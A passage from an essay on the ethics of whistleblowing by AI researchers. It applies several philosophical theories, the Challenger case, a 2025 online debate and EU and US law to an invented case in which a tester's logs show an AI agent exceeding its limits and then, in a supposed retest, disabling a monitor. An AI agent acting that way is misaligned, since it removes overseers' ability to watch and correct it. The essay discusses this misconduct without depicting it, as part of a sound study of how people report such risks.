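Davis based his own theory on the observation that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal", as quoted in *Whistleblowing* (Oxford University Press). He concluded that their duty comes from their complicity in a wrong rather than from their ability to prevent harm.

On his theory, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone suitable who represents it, when all of these are true:

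- She learned it through her work for an organisation.
- She is a voluntary member of that organisation.
- She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong.
- She believes her work will contribute to the wrong if she doesn't reveal what she knows.
- She has good reasons for both beliefs.
- Both beliefs are true.

This deals with each paradox. People who take part in a wrong can have a stronger moral obligation than people who happen to see one, so the duty may hold even when it requires a heavy sacrifice. The wrong doesn't have to involve physical harm. An employee can stop being a party to a wrong by revealing it, even if nobody puts it right.

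The theory has its own problems. It implies that a cleaner who reads an alarming log has no duty to disclose it, because his work doesn't contribute to the wrong, yet he surely has some duty to warn people. It may also require an employee to make a disclosure that costs her family its income and changes nothing. And it requires her beliefs to be true, so she can have excellent grounds for thinking she has a duty and still be wrong.

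*Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024), a paper in Philosophical Studies, would extend complicity to some of the people Davis leaves out. It argues that silence can itself make someone complicit, for instance when many people in a company know about negligence and say nothing. Its reasoning is that people who deliberate together owe each other certain contributions, such as reporting a colleague's misconduct. That covers a capabilities researcher who never worked on the tests but sits in the launch meeting and knows that the others are misinformed.

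### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Davis tested his theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttles. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of each booster. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that people could die if the seals failed.

On 27 January 1986, the evening before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference to wait. The forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch, and they thought cold seals might close too slowly. According to TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision*, 34 people at three sites took part in the call. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat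 and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol approved the launch. The next day, Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

The engineers had no precise calculation of how long the seals would take to close at that temperature. That night, they had to show that launching was unsafe, whereas in earlier launch reviews, someone who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe.

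Under De George's conditions, Boisjoly had no duty to go public that night. The threatened harm was serious and he had told his superiors, but his evidence was incomplete, and a midnight call to a newspaper would probably not have stopped the launch. Taken literally, the conditions didn't even permit him to go public, because he hadn't gone to Thiokol's board. That seems wrong when he had only hours to do so and seven lives were at stake. The requirement to exhaust internal channels needs an exception for emergencies.

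Still, a newspaper was the wrong place to look for help. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Taking the objection one step further up the chain, to an official with authority over the launch, might have done far more good than publicity. The hypothetical tester is in a similar position until the senior officer hears about her three runs.

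Davis was more interested in what Boisjoly did afterwards. Boisjoly testified before the commission and gave it internal documents, which contradicted some managers' account. Colleagues shunned him, and he later left the company. His testimony is puzzling on the standard theory, because the crew were already dead. On Davis's theory, Boisjoly's own work was part of what the commission was trying to establish, so keeping quiet would have helped to produce a false record.

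Davis's critics reply that he misread the case, because honest testimony could still prevent harm by helping the commission find the cause and make later crews safer. This seems right, and it makes Challenger a weak example of missing harm, though still a good example of burden. Boisjoly was also answering an official inquiry, which takes less justification than calling a reporter because a witness who gives a misleading answer actively deceives people.

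### Is reporting an ordinary part of the job?

De George and Davis both treat disclosure as exceptional. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) call this approach the "Extrema Ratio" view (Latin for last resort), on which a whistleblower performs an extraordinary act of conscience. They contrast it with the "Deontic" view, on which reporting is an ordinary duty at work that lets an organisation correct itself. They discuss Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents about mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies in 2013, and argue that it helps to use the two views together.

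Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola have defended the duty-based view at length elsewhere. They base it on what it means to hold an office. Officials have powers for a certain purpose, so they must be able to explain to one another how they use them. When somebody uses an office for something else, the others owe it to each other to bring that into the open. This duty is an ordinary part of the work, like keeping records, and it applies even when no serious harm is imminent.

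This explains internal escalation better than De George or Davis. A tester can tell the senior officer about an odd result without suspecting a disaster or any wrongdoing, because she is accounting for her own work and asking the company to account for how it uses that work.

The argument is harder to extend to disclosure outside a private company. Ceva and Bocchiola write mainly about public institutions, where officials ultimately act in the public's name. A frontier developer's staff act in the company's name, with powers the public never gave them. One could answer that a developer that promises outsiders it will test its models becomes answerable to them for that testing. That would support telling a regulator when the company breaks its promise, but it would not justify taking every disagreement about a release outside the company.

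The main objection to routine external disclosure is that it would damage the internal reporting channels it is meant to support. If managers expected testers to take each unresolved dispute to the press, they would show testers less and write less down, and colleagues would be slower to admit mistakes. Defenders of disclosure as a last resort can therefore argue that keeping it rare helps keep internal reporting honest. But they have to accept that it is no use if the system launches before the researcher has tried everything else. The duty-based view seems right for reports within the company, and something closer to the last-resort view for disclosure to newspapers. Reporting to regulators falls between the two, because regulators can keep a report confidential and have staff who can check it.

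### Can anyone demand a ruinous sacrifice?

Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, objects to the idea of a duty to blow the whistle. He cites a study in which Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe interviewed whistleblowers. About two thirds had lost their jobs or had to retire, and employers in their field had blacklisted them. A similar share had severe financial problems, and 84% reported severe depression or anxiety. These figures show how bad the consequences can be, but they probably exaggerate the average risk, because an employee who is thanked for reporting a fault seldom thinks of herself as a whistleblower.

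Mathieu Bouville then asks readers to imagine selling their house, car and other belongings and sending the money to starving people abroad. This would save more lives than most whistleblowers have, yet almost nobody does it. He concludes that people who say there is a duty to save lives, whatever the personal sacrifice, are setting a rule for others that they don't follow.

He also criticises the usual argument that the duty exists but other duties, such as those to one's family, can override it. He calls this bad faith because he thinks the employee is making a choice while pretending to obey a rule. He would rather she admit that she doesn't want to sacrifice her career.

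His argument is strong against an unlimited duty but weaker against a limited one. Most people don't give away everything they own, but that doesn't show they have no duty to give anything. A parent who says her children need her income may be giving a real reason, since they will suffer if she loses it. The comparison with charity also leaves out responsibility for the danger. Someone who helped build a faulty agent has a stronger reason to warn its users than to relieve a famine she did nothing to cause.

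An act can be both required and heroic. A firefighter who enters a burning house may be doing exactly what her job requires, and people admire her because most of us would be too frightened. Bouville overlooks such cases when he adds that nobody can consistently call whistleblowing both mandatory and heroic, because heroes go beyond their duty.

He makes a stronger point when he complains that De George's conditions leave out the employee's own situation. A researcher with savings and several job offers can risk more than one whose visa depends on her employer. But if the prospect of ruin cancels the duty, a company could free its staff from their duties by threatening them more severely. The better conclusion is that the company is then to blame for the silence, and that a law protecting the researcher restores some of her duty by reducing what she stands to lose.

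A message to the senior officer usually carries little personal risk, so Bouville's argument hardly applies to it. A confidential report to a regulator is riskier for the researcher, and an interview on the record could end a career. The duty should therefore be strongest inside the company and weaken with each step outside, unless the danger being reported also grows.

### The invented case, condition by condition

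Nine days before the launch, the tester has told only her manager. De George's conditions apply to her at that point as follows.

| De George's condition | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|
| Serious and considerable harm | Unknown until someone works out what the agent did in the three runs |
| Superiors told | Yes, her manager |
| Internal channels exhausted | No. The senior officer and the board haven't heard |
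| Convincing documents | Partly. The logs show that the agent exceeded its limits in three runs, but they don't show that launching is wrong |
| Strong evidence that publicity would prevent the harm | No |

She is neither obliged nor permitted to go public. But she can change two of the answers within a day by writing to the senior officer and asking for a closer look at the logs.

Davis's conditions give a similar result for different reasons:

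| Davis's condition | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|
| Learned through her work | Yes |
| Voluntary member | Yes |
| Believes the company is doing serious wrong | Probably not. Her manager may have made an honest mistake |
| Believes her work will contribute if she is silent | Yes, if management uses her tests to claim that testing is complete |
| Good reasons for both beliefs | No |
| Both beliefs true | Nobody knows yet |

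The capabilities researcher who heard about the runs at lunch helped build the agent, so his work would contribute more directly to any wrong. But he hasn't seen the logs, and a story heard at lunch doesn't justify believing that his employer is doing something terrible.

Now suppose that she escalates the finding, and a retest shows that the agent was disabling a monitor. The senior officer tells her to delete the result, and the board tells a regulator that the tests found nothing. Both theories now support telling the regulator. She has a record of a serious fault, she has tried every channel, and her work is about to support a lie. The regulator can check her record and stop the launch, so she also has good evidence that telling it would help. She therefore has a duty to tell it, unless doing so would require an extreme sacrifice.

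### When the danger is a probability and nobody has done wrong

More likely, the retest settles very little. Suppose the senior officer and the board read everything, take advice, and conclude that the chance of an accident that kills 50,000 people is one in a thousand. They describe the risk honestly to the authorities, break no law, and decide to launch. The tester thinks this is a terrible decision.

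De George writes of harm that a product "will" do, and this agent will almost certainly do none. If we read him to include risks, he doesn't say how large a risk must be, and his demand for documents becomes hard to meet. The researcher might convince an impartial observer that the probability of harm is one in a thousand, but she can't use her logs to show that the company is wrong to accept that risk, because that is a question about values.

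The requirement of strong evidence that disclosure will work fits even less well. If publicity had a one in ten chance of stopping the accident, it would save five of the 50 expected deaths (50,000 divided by 1,000), which is a good reason to speak. Yet the chance that her disclosure prevents an accident is only one in 10,000, so she could never have strong evidence that it will. On De George's theory, she could therefore never have a duty to disclose, however bad the accident would be.

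Replacing his conditions with a calculation of expected deaths creates a different problem, because anybody can invent a tiny probability. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths. A researcher therefore needs evidence for the probability, such as repeated tests or estimates from colleagues who don't share her views. She also needs to weigh how many similar warnings would be mistaken.

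William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests a possible limit in *Principles for the AGI Race*, where he writes that a one in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high. He also predicts that companies will face many decisions about such risks as their models improve, "each time rolling the dice" on whether a model is dangerous. If a company took 50 independent risks of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5%. Linda Keen kept the Chalk River reactor closed over a risk she put at one in 1,000, though of a much smaller disaster. She could compare that risk with international standards, which AI testers don't have.

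Davis's theory has trouble here too, because it requires a serious wrong. The tester could argue that the company wrongs people by exposing them to a risk they never agreed to, and some moral philosophers would accept this. But drivers and power stations also impose small risks on people who haven't agreed to them, so she would have to explain why this risk is too large or its benefits too small. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, didn't accuse the company of wrongdoing, so on Davis's theory he had no duty to warn anyone.

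The case for a duty is stronger when the company hides the risk. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. If a developer's testers put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and the company calls it negligible in its prospectus, the testers can show a contradiction without settling how much risk is acceptable. A tester who only disagrees with an honest, lawful decision may tell a regulator why, but it is hard to argue that she must give a journalist her company's data.

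### The dispute over taking a public stance

She could also state her opinion without sharing any data. In 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about whether people in her position should do that. Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau started the argument with a post called "Safety researchers should take a public stance". They argued that AI company employees who believe the race to build AGI might kill everyone, and who would prefer an international ban, should say so in public even if they keep their jobs.

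Bagiński and Buteau want employees to speak publicly mainly because it would help them coordinate. Many people might support a ban if they knew that others would too, but each sees colleagues working as usual and assumes that a ban is hopeless. Public statements would show them how many others agree. Bagiński and Buteau also worry that an employee who hides her views will slowly adopt her employer's, and that her silence gives cover to people who joined for the money. They want influential employees to press for a rule against retaliation, and they want the wider safety community to praise those who speak and be very sceptical about the motives of those who join quietly.

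Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally, disagreed. He doubted that governments would agree to a ban or carry it out well, and he did not think the technical problem was so hard that only a ban could help. He expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy people in the company whose decisions he wanted to influence. He worried that senior managers would start to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them about things like safer training methods. He wasn't very worried that a company would fire someone for one remark. He recommended that anyone who wanted to change a company's culture write a well-argued internal memo or post alarming test results where many colleagues would see them.

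Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about extinction from AI, replied that this silence misleads policymakers, who look to the people building AI for signs of danger. If those people talk cheerfully about technical progress and never mention that they wish the race would stop, politicians conclude that the experts have the danger under control. He thought that a dozen respected researchers at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. He suggested that a researcher could mention this wish briefly on a podcast before discussing her technical work. If the company responded by barring her from interviews, he thought she should consider leaving and giving that as her reason.

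Nanda admitted that listeners to his interviews might draw wrong conclusions if they assumed he was telling them everything he thought. He accepted this risk because he thought listeners should expect an employee of a large company to speak with care, and because interviews were a small part of what he could achieve. He and Soares still agreed on some things. Nanda supported efforts to change opinion within companies, and Soares said such efforts were probably better than a public statement for a researcher with no public profile.

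One Anthropic researcher in the discussion often told colleagues that a long worldwide moratorium would be an improvement, and found the social consequences minor. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when he hardly minded whether he left. He suggested looking for statements that a company could not fire someone for without being obviously unjust.

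Two objections to the post deserve more weight than they got. Calling for a pause too early may use up political support that would be more useful later, when the evidence is better. And if a community rewards people for taking a public stance, some will exaggerate their fears to keep their friends. Bagiński and Buteau said they didn't want people to state views they don't hold, but policymakers would still learn less from public statements if they suspected social pressure behind them.

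Events in 2026 changed some of what Nanda's argument relied on, though it is unclear whether he has changed his mind. He had written that he would be surprised if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for all the companies, including their own, to be shut down. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked for regulation and a slower pace, which is milder than asking for a shutdown, so his forecast wasn't strictly wrong. He had also pointed out that the companies' heads weren't asking to stop. In September Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and Sam Altman agreed.

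This supports Soares's belief that such views could become respectable inside the companies. Nanda could also now argue that one more researcher's opinion adds less when chief executives say these things themselves, and that the researcher's influence over a particular training method may matter more.

### Facts and opinions

Nanda and Soares were arguing about opinions. A tester who tells a regulator that an agent exceeded its limits in three of 40 runs is disclosing a fact, and the regulator can ask for the logs and order a retest. If she says on a podcast that she wishes the industry would slow down, she is expressing an opinion that reveals no company secret, and others can check little beyond whether she is sincere.

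De George and Davis designed their conditions for disclosing facts. It would be absurd to require a researcher to exhaust every internal channel before she says that she favours a treaty, so she needs less justification to voice an opinion publicly. There is also less reason to think that she owes the public her opinions, because most of the arguments are already available and outside experts can make them too. By contrast, only a few people know about the three runs, and nobody else can disclose them if those people stay silent.

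An insider's opinion can still be evidence. Voters may reasonably want to know whether the people who build a technology are afraid of it. But they would learn more from a staff survey with a known response rate than from a few employees who volunteer their views on a podcast.

A researcher also has a stronger duty not to mislead people than to inform them. She can decline to discuss a release, but if she gives an interview about how carefully her company tests its models while believing the tests are worthless, she has created a false belief and should correct it. This supports much of Soares's position, but only for researchers who speak in public.

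A remark like "If you had seen what I've seen, you wouldn't sleep" is hard to classify because it sounds like an opinion but hints at secret facts. It may frighten people without telling them anything they can use. A researcher who has important facts should take them to somebody who can examine them.

### What speaking can cost other people

The theories ask for so much evidence partly because a disclosure can harm people other than the researcher, most obviously when it is a false alarm. Suppose that one in 20 unexplained results like hers reflects a serious fault. If testers took every such result to the press, readers would see 19 false alarms for each real one and would soon stop paying attention. A senior officer who received the same 20 reports could sort out most of them in a week or two.

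Losing access can do more lasting damage. A company that suspects a leak may let fewer people see its test results, leaving fewer people to notice the next fault. The researcher may also lose her access, and with it the chance to find out whether her first warning was right. This risk is a reason to choose the recipient carefully, but companies can also use it as an excuse to discourage disclosure. If every disclosure threatens access and access is always worth keeping, nobody will ever disclose anything. She should therefore ask what she expects to do with her access, and by when.

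A detailed account of how an agent got round a safeguard could teach attackers to do it on purpose, and test results that show which biological questions a model answers too well could also be dangerous. A researcher can often leave those details out. A regulator needs to know that the safeguard failed in three runs and where the company keeps the logs, and can ask for the exact instructions through a secure channel. The public needs less detail than the regulator does.

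For these reasons, a researcher should normally go to a regulator before a journalist. She might reasonably go to a journalist first if the regulator has no power over the danger, or if it has ignored a clear warning and time is short.

### Does resigning quietly meet the duty?

A researcher who has lost confidence in her employer may simply want to leave. If she resigns without telling anyone why, she stops helping to build something she thinks is dangerous, but her leaving does not reduce the danger.

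Under De George's theory, resigning changes almost nothing about a researcher's duty, because the duty depends on the harm and on what she can prove. His conditions may even be harder to meet after she resigns, since she no longer has access to internal channels and probably had to return her documents.

Davis's theory limits whistleblowing to current employees, as CIO Wiki notes. A tester could then escape the duty by resigning on Monday, even if the company launches its agent on Friday and cites her tests as evidence that it is safe. That can't be right, because her work still contributes to the wrong. It would be better to drop the limit and say that she remains responsible for what others do with her work, at least while she could correct them.

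Bouville cites a practical argument from an engineering textbook for leaving first, which is that protest is often most effective from someone who has already resigned. He concludes that an employee can either sacrifice everything and perhaps be heard, or sacrifice part of it to no purpose. The record of 2026 is less bleak, because Coxon had a large audience and public support from senior colleagues. But his warning was general, and a tester who has found a specific fault will usually do better to report it while she can still open the logs and answer questions.

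In his resignation post, quoted in Fortune, Coxon asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or take the chance to call for different conditions. He was asking for opinions, and nobody owes the public an explanation of every career decision. Someone who leaves because she dislikes the company's strategy, for example, may keep her reasons private.

A researcher who resigns owes more if she knows about a particular danger. Before she leaves, she should give her findings in writing to someone with the authority to act, say what she thinks they mean, and ask for confirmation of receipt. If that person considers them fairly and reaches a different judgment, she has usually done what her job required and can leave quietly. If the company buries the findings or lies about them, resigning doesn't end her duty. In the invented case, a tester who resigned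 on the day her manager put off the retest would leave the senior officer unaware of the three runs nine days before the launch.

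## How does the duty compare with a citizen's duty to report wrongdoing?

A tester who resigns is still a citizen, and governments of all kinds ask their citizens to report crime. If citizens do have a duty to report it, researchers have that duty too, whatever their contracts say, and their jobs might add very little to it.

### Delmas's argument

Candice Delmas (2014), in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, asks whether this is a genuine moral duty. She begins with the case she thinks a government would make, which she calls the Preserving Stability Argument:

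1. The state provides peace, security and the rule of law to everyone within its borders.
2. Citizens ought to help produce these benefits.
3. Crime and corruption undermine them.
4. The state has to enforce the law if it is to go on providing them.
5. Reports from the public are a vital tool of law enforcement.
6. So citizens have a moral duty to report crime and corruption to the authorities.

This duty would bind everyone, in every country, and cover every crime. Delmas thinks that is much too broad, and she adds two conditions.

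The first condition is that the conduct must be a genuine wrong. Governments can make almost anything a crime. People in Nazi Germany reported neighbours for listening to foreign radio, and nobody had a moral duty to do that. Delmas limits the duty to crimes that are harmful or wrong in themselves, and to corruption that undermines public trust. She includes some misconduct in private companies, such as fraud, so a developer's deliberate deception of investors about its safety tests would meet this condition.

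The second condition is that the authority has the will and the power to hold wrongdoers to account. Delmas argues that the Italian authorities lacked the power to do this in Mafia territory until at least the 1990s. Officials in the segregated American South had the power but not the will to prosecute white people who attacked black people. Whether an authority meets this condition depends on how it actually behaves, even if propaganda has persuaded citizens to trust it. Protecting the people who report to it is one sign that it does.

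It may still be worth reporting to an unreliable authority, because a report that officials ignored can become evidence later. Unreliability therefore seems to weaken the duty without always removing it. Delmas comes close to this view when she writes that residents of American neighbourhoods with bad policing have "a weaker duty, if any" to report crime to the police.

Delmas argues that when the authority is unreliable, citizens who know of serious government wrongdoing have a duty to reveal it to the public, usually through the press, even if that is illegal and risky. People report to an authority to stop a wrong, so a report that changes nothing has failed. Telling the public can be worthwhile even if the wrong continues, because informed citizens make better decisions together and have something like a right to know. She accepts that the personal sacrifice can override this duty, and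 she expects people to take care over what they release.

She applies this last step only to governments. In a note, she says she thinks the answer will differ for private crime and corporate corruption. AI researchers therefore can't simply apply the step to their employers.

Delmas also argues that civic duties are meant to require more than obedience to the law, in reply to people who think reporting is optional wherever no law requires it. If someone had information about a missing child and ignored an AMBER alert, a public appeal for help in finding the child, we would rightly blame her for failing in a duty, whether or not the law required her to call. By the same reasoning, a researcher can't excuse her silence by pointing out that California's AI law doesn't require her to speak.

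The missing child example may show less than Delmas wants, though, because the caller's duty may be a duty to rescue rather than a duty to report wrongdoing. A phone call takes almost no effort and could save a life, so she would have to make it even if the child had wandered off and nobody had committed a crime.

### Rescue at small cost

The duty to rescue applies to anyone who knows that somebody is in serious danger and can help with little risk or sacrifice. It doesn't depend on a crime or on citizenship, and people often fulfil it just by calling for help. It therefore fits better than Delmas's duty when a researcher has found a dangerous fault but suspects nobody of wrongdoing.

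Most American states don't legally enforce a citizen's duty to report wrongdoing. Patricia Grande Montana's *Watch or Report?* describes five Florida teenagers who filmed a disabled man drowning in July 2017 and laughed at him. None of them helped or called anyone, and Florida law, like that of most states, didn't require bystanders to help.

Even the federal offence of misprision of felony normally requires proof of concealment as well as silence. Under *18 U.S.C. § 4*, someone who knows of a federal felony, "conceals" it and doesn't promptly report it can go to prison for up to three years. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)*, requires proof that the defendant took an active step to hide the crime and knew it was a federal felony. It states that merely failing to report a felony is not a crime. The courts haven't been entirely consistent,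 though. *First Circuit Allows Guilty Plea for Misprision to Stand* (2008) discusses a case in which another appeals court upheld a conviction without proof of an active step.

Some states go further and require people, to varying degrees, to rescue or report. Kaufman's *Protectors of Predators or Prey* (2019) finds such laws in 29 American states and dozens of foreign countries, but American prosecutors seldom if ever use them. The Massachusetts law, reproduced in Kaufman's *Reports of crimes to law enforcement officials*, covers only people who are at the scene of a rape, murder, manslaughter or armed robbery and can safely report it. Vermont has a wider law, published in Vermont Statutes Online as *Emergency medical care*. It requires anyone who knows that another person faces grave physical harm to give reasonable help, unless helping would be dangerous or interfere with important duties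 to others, or someone else is already helping. The maximum fine for breaking it is $100.

In France, failing to help a person in danger is punishable by up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, according to the government guide *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?* from Service-Public. The danger must be imminent, and the witness must know about it and be able to help without putting anyone at risk. In Germany, people who have credible information about certain planned crimes, such as murder or robbery, can go to prison for up to five years if they don't report them while the crimes can still be prevented, according to the translation of the Criminal Code published by the legal database juris.

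Even these laws wouldn't require the tester in the invented case to report her three runs, because she doesn't know of anyone in imminent danger and nobody is planning a murder. Legislators also have reasons not to turn every moral duty into a legal one. Stanford Law School's *Turning Bystanders into Upstanders Amid Sexual Crimes* (2018) mentions the worry that duties to report will lead to more false reports. If AI staff could go to prison for missing a danger, they would probably report every odd result to protect themselves.

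### Five differences between a citizen and a researcher

| | Citizen who witnesses a crime | AI researcher who finds a danger |
|---|---|---|
| How she came by the knowledge | Usually by chance | Through her work, and often by looking for it |
| Whether she chose the position | Usually not | Yes |
| Whether she contributes to the danger | Usually not | Often, by building the model or by supplying results that help to justify its release |
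| What she risks by reporting | Often little, but sometimes violence | Her job, and perhaps her career or visa |
| Whether she promised confidentiality | No | Almost always |

The first three differences tend to make the researcher's duty stronger. A citizen doesn't have to go looking for wrongdoing, but a tester has agreed to look for problems. She also chose the job, so she has less reason to complain that its duties are unfair to her.

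The capabilities researcher in the invented case is closer to an ordinary witness, because he heard about the three runs over lunch. Belgian law, in the collection of foreign statutes on Kaufman's website, excuses people who learn of a danger only from someone asking them for help if the circumstances gave them reason to think the request wasn't serious. Nobody asked the capabilities researcher for help, but the rule suggests a sensible standard for second-hand knowledge. He should take the story seriously enough to ask whether the senior officer knows, without treating it as proven.

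Some countries also punish people more severely for failing to help when they caused the danger. In Angola the maximum sentence rises from 18 months to three years. Andorra has a similar rule, and its courts can also ban people from their profession for up to six years if that profession obliged them to help. These laws show that a general duty to help can exist alongside a special duty for people with more responsibility, though they don't settle the moral question.

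The other two differences make it harder to justify requiring a researcher to report concerns outside the company. She usually risks more than a witness to a burglary, though a witness to a gang murder may risk far more than she does. Delmas says ordinary citizens can't have a duty to risk their lives to report a crime.

A promise of confidentiality gives the company some claim to the researcher's silence, but countries disagree about how much such promises should count. French law puts the duty to help someone in danger above professional secrecy. German law lets clergy keep secret what people tell them as spiritual advisers. It also lets lawyers and doctors keep a client's or patient's confidences about a planned crime if they earnestly tried to prevent it, unless the crime is murder or one of a few other very serious offences.

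The German exceptions make sense because people might stop seeking help from priests, doctors and lawyers if they expected to be reported. An AI company's confidentiality rules mostly protect its designs and business plans. The company can reasonably want to keep these secret, but a researcher can often report a danger to a regulator without revealing many of them.

### Where the comparison fails

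Someone who reports a burglary tells the police about an illegal act that has already happened. But a researcher may be worried about a release that is legal and will probably cause no harm. Delmas's argument gives the researcher little guidance in that case, because an honest decision to take a risk may not be wrongdoing.

The duty to rescue doesn't require a wrong, but it usually involves a particular person in immediate danger, and French law makes this a condition. The condition makes sense for emergencies on the street, because a distant danger leaves time to check the facts or find someone better placed to help. With a dangerous AI model, the last good chance to act may come long before the harm does. If attackers might steal a model and misuse it a year after the company builds it, the time to warn someone is before the theft. Even if the harm is far off, a researcher should therefore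 ask how soon it will be too late to prevent it.

Outsiders find it hard to check an AI researcher's safety claims. When a citizen reports a burglary, the police can visit the house, but newspaper readers can't repeat a test on an unreleased model. This weakens Delmas's argument for telling the public, because a claim people can't check may not help them make better decisions, especially if the company denies it.

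A researcher thus depends more than most witnesses on having an authority that can get inside the company, demand the logs and understand them.

### Can researchers rely on AI regulators?

The European Union's AI Office has the powers that Delmas's second condition requires, at least on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the European Commission can interview company staff during investigations and cut a company off from the European market, and that the AI Office was adding 38 staff.

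Whether the office is willing to use these powers is harder to judge. Just before the powers took effect, Joana Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted a Commission official who promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers. A trade group for small technology companies complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". The Commission was also under pressure from President Trump, who accused it of robbing American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. That fine is some evidence that the Commission will act against large American companies even when their government objects.

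The office has since sent its first formal requests for information, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the requests concerned the security of models, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents at AI companies as the first real test of the new rules. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November.

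These are reasonable signs that the office is willing to act, but asking questions is much easier than stopping a launch. An industry executive quoted by Help Net Security expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. That might suit a worried tester, because an order to withdraw a dangerous agent would protect people sooner than a fine. In the invented case, though, the office would have nine days to read her report, get the logs and decide what to do, and nobody yet knows whether it can work that fast.

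The office does well on Delmas's other sign of reliability, how people who report are treated, because its tool for insiders is anonymous. Its tool for ordinary complaints is not anonymous and doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. A researcher therefore has a safer way to report a dangerous model than a member of the public does, and so has one less excuse for leaving the reporting to someone else.

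California's authorities are less reliable for this purpose, because the state's AI law mainly requires disclosure and its penalties are small for a large developer. A researcher who can prove that her employer lied can usefully report it to the state. But if the employer has honestly described a risk that she thinks is far too high, state officials may be unable to do much even if they agree with her. Protection for people who report is also patchy. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that even the proposed federal law could leave out evaluators under contract to test frontier models.

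The same regulator can be reliable for one kind of report and nearly useless for another. A researcher in Europe who knows that her company is hiding a serious test result should normally tell the AI Office, provided the company has refused to correct it and she can report without ruinous harm to herself. Delmas's argument supports this, and her doubts about bad authorities don't yet give the researcher a good reason to stay silent.

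When no regulator has power over a danger, part of Delmas's reasoning about the public applies to companies too. Voters who must decide whether to regulate AI need to know what it can do, just as they need to know what their government is doing. But a company doesn't act in their name, and voters often can't check a researcher's claim. The researcher might do better to tell a legislator, who can call other witnesses and change the law. The case for going public is stronger if a regulator has clear evidence of a grave danger and deliberately neither acts on it nor discloses it, because that may be government wrongdoing of the kind Delmas had in mind.

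### What a former employee still owes

The duties to warn and to report don't come from the job, so a researcher who leaves must still act if she knows the company is lying about a serious danger. She no longer has to run tests or keep track of new models.

"Civic duty" is a slightly misleading name for this minimum. Many AI researchers work in countries where they aren't citizens, and a faulty agent can harm people anywhere. A Canadian who used to work for an American company has a natural duty to warn people in Brazil if she knows its agent endangers them. Citizenship, or long residence, adds a duty to support the institutions that manage such dangers, for instance by answering a legislator's questions truthfully.

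A sceptic could argue that these general duties explain everything people attribute to the researcher's role, and that a cleaner with the same knowledge and access would have just as strong a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, can accept that people should do different things because their positions differ, even though everyone has the same basic duty to do the most good.

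A citizen's duty to report wrongdoing covers dramatic cases well. If a retest shows that an AI agent was disabling a monitor and the company decides to hide this, anyone who can prove it should tell someone able to act. A researcher's job may make her silence worse, particularly if she helped create the danger, but she would have a duty to report it even without the job.

It works much less well for the three unexplained runs, which may mean nothing. A cleaner who happened to see them in the log could reasonably leave them to the testers, but the tester has to report them because her colleagues rely on her to look. The sceptic can reply that everyone has a general duty not to let down people who rely on them, and that this explains the tester's duty too. That may be right, but then taking the job means the general duty requires something of her that it doesn't require of the cleaner.

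## How does the duty compare with a soldier's duty to refuse and report?

Being a soldier changes a person's duties more than almost any civilian job does. A soldier must obey orders that anyone else could ignore, and the law also specifies which orders he must refuse and what he must report. Armies have therefore had to work out in some detail what a subordinate should do when his superiors are or might be wrong.

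### Which orders a soldier must refuse

US military law presumes that every order is lawful except "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime", according to lawyers cited by Rizzo in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*. A soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can face a court martial.

Obedience is a poor defence for a soldier who carries out a criminal order. After the Second World War, the charter of the Nuremberg Tribunal let judges reduce a defendant's sentence because he had followed a superior's order, but never acquit him for that reason. In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission restated the principle that a person who acts on orders remains responsible under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024) calls this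 the "no defence" school.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court, is more lenient. Under the text given in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, someone who commits a crime on orders escapes responsibility only if all three of these are true:

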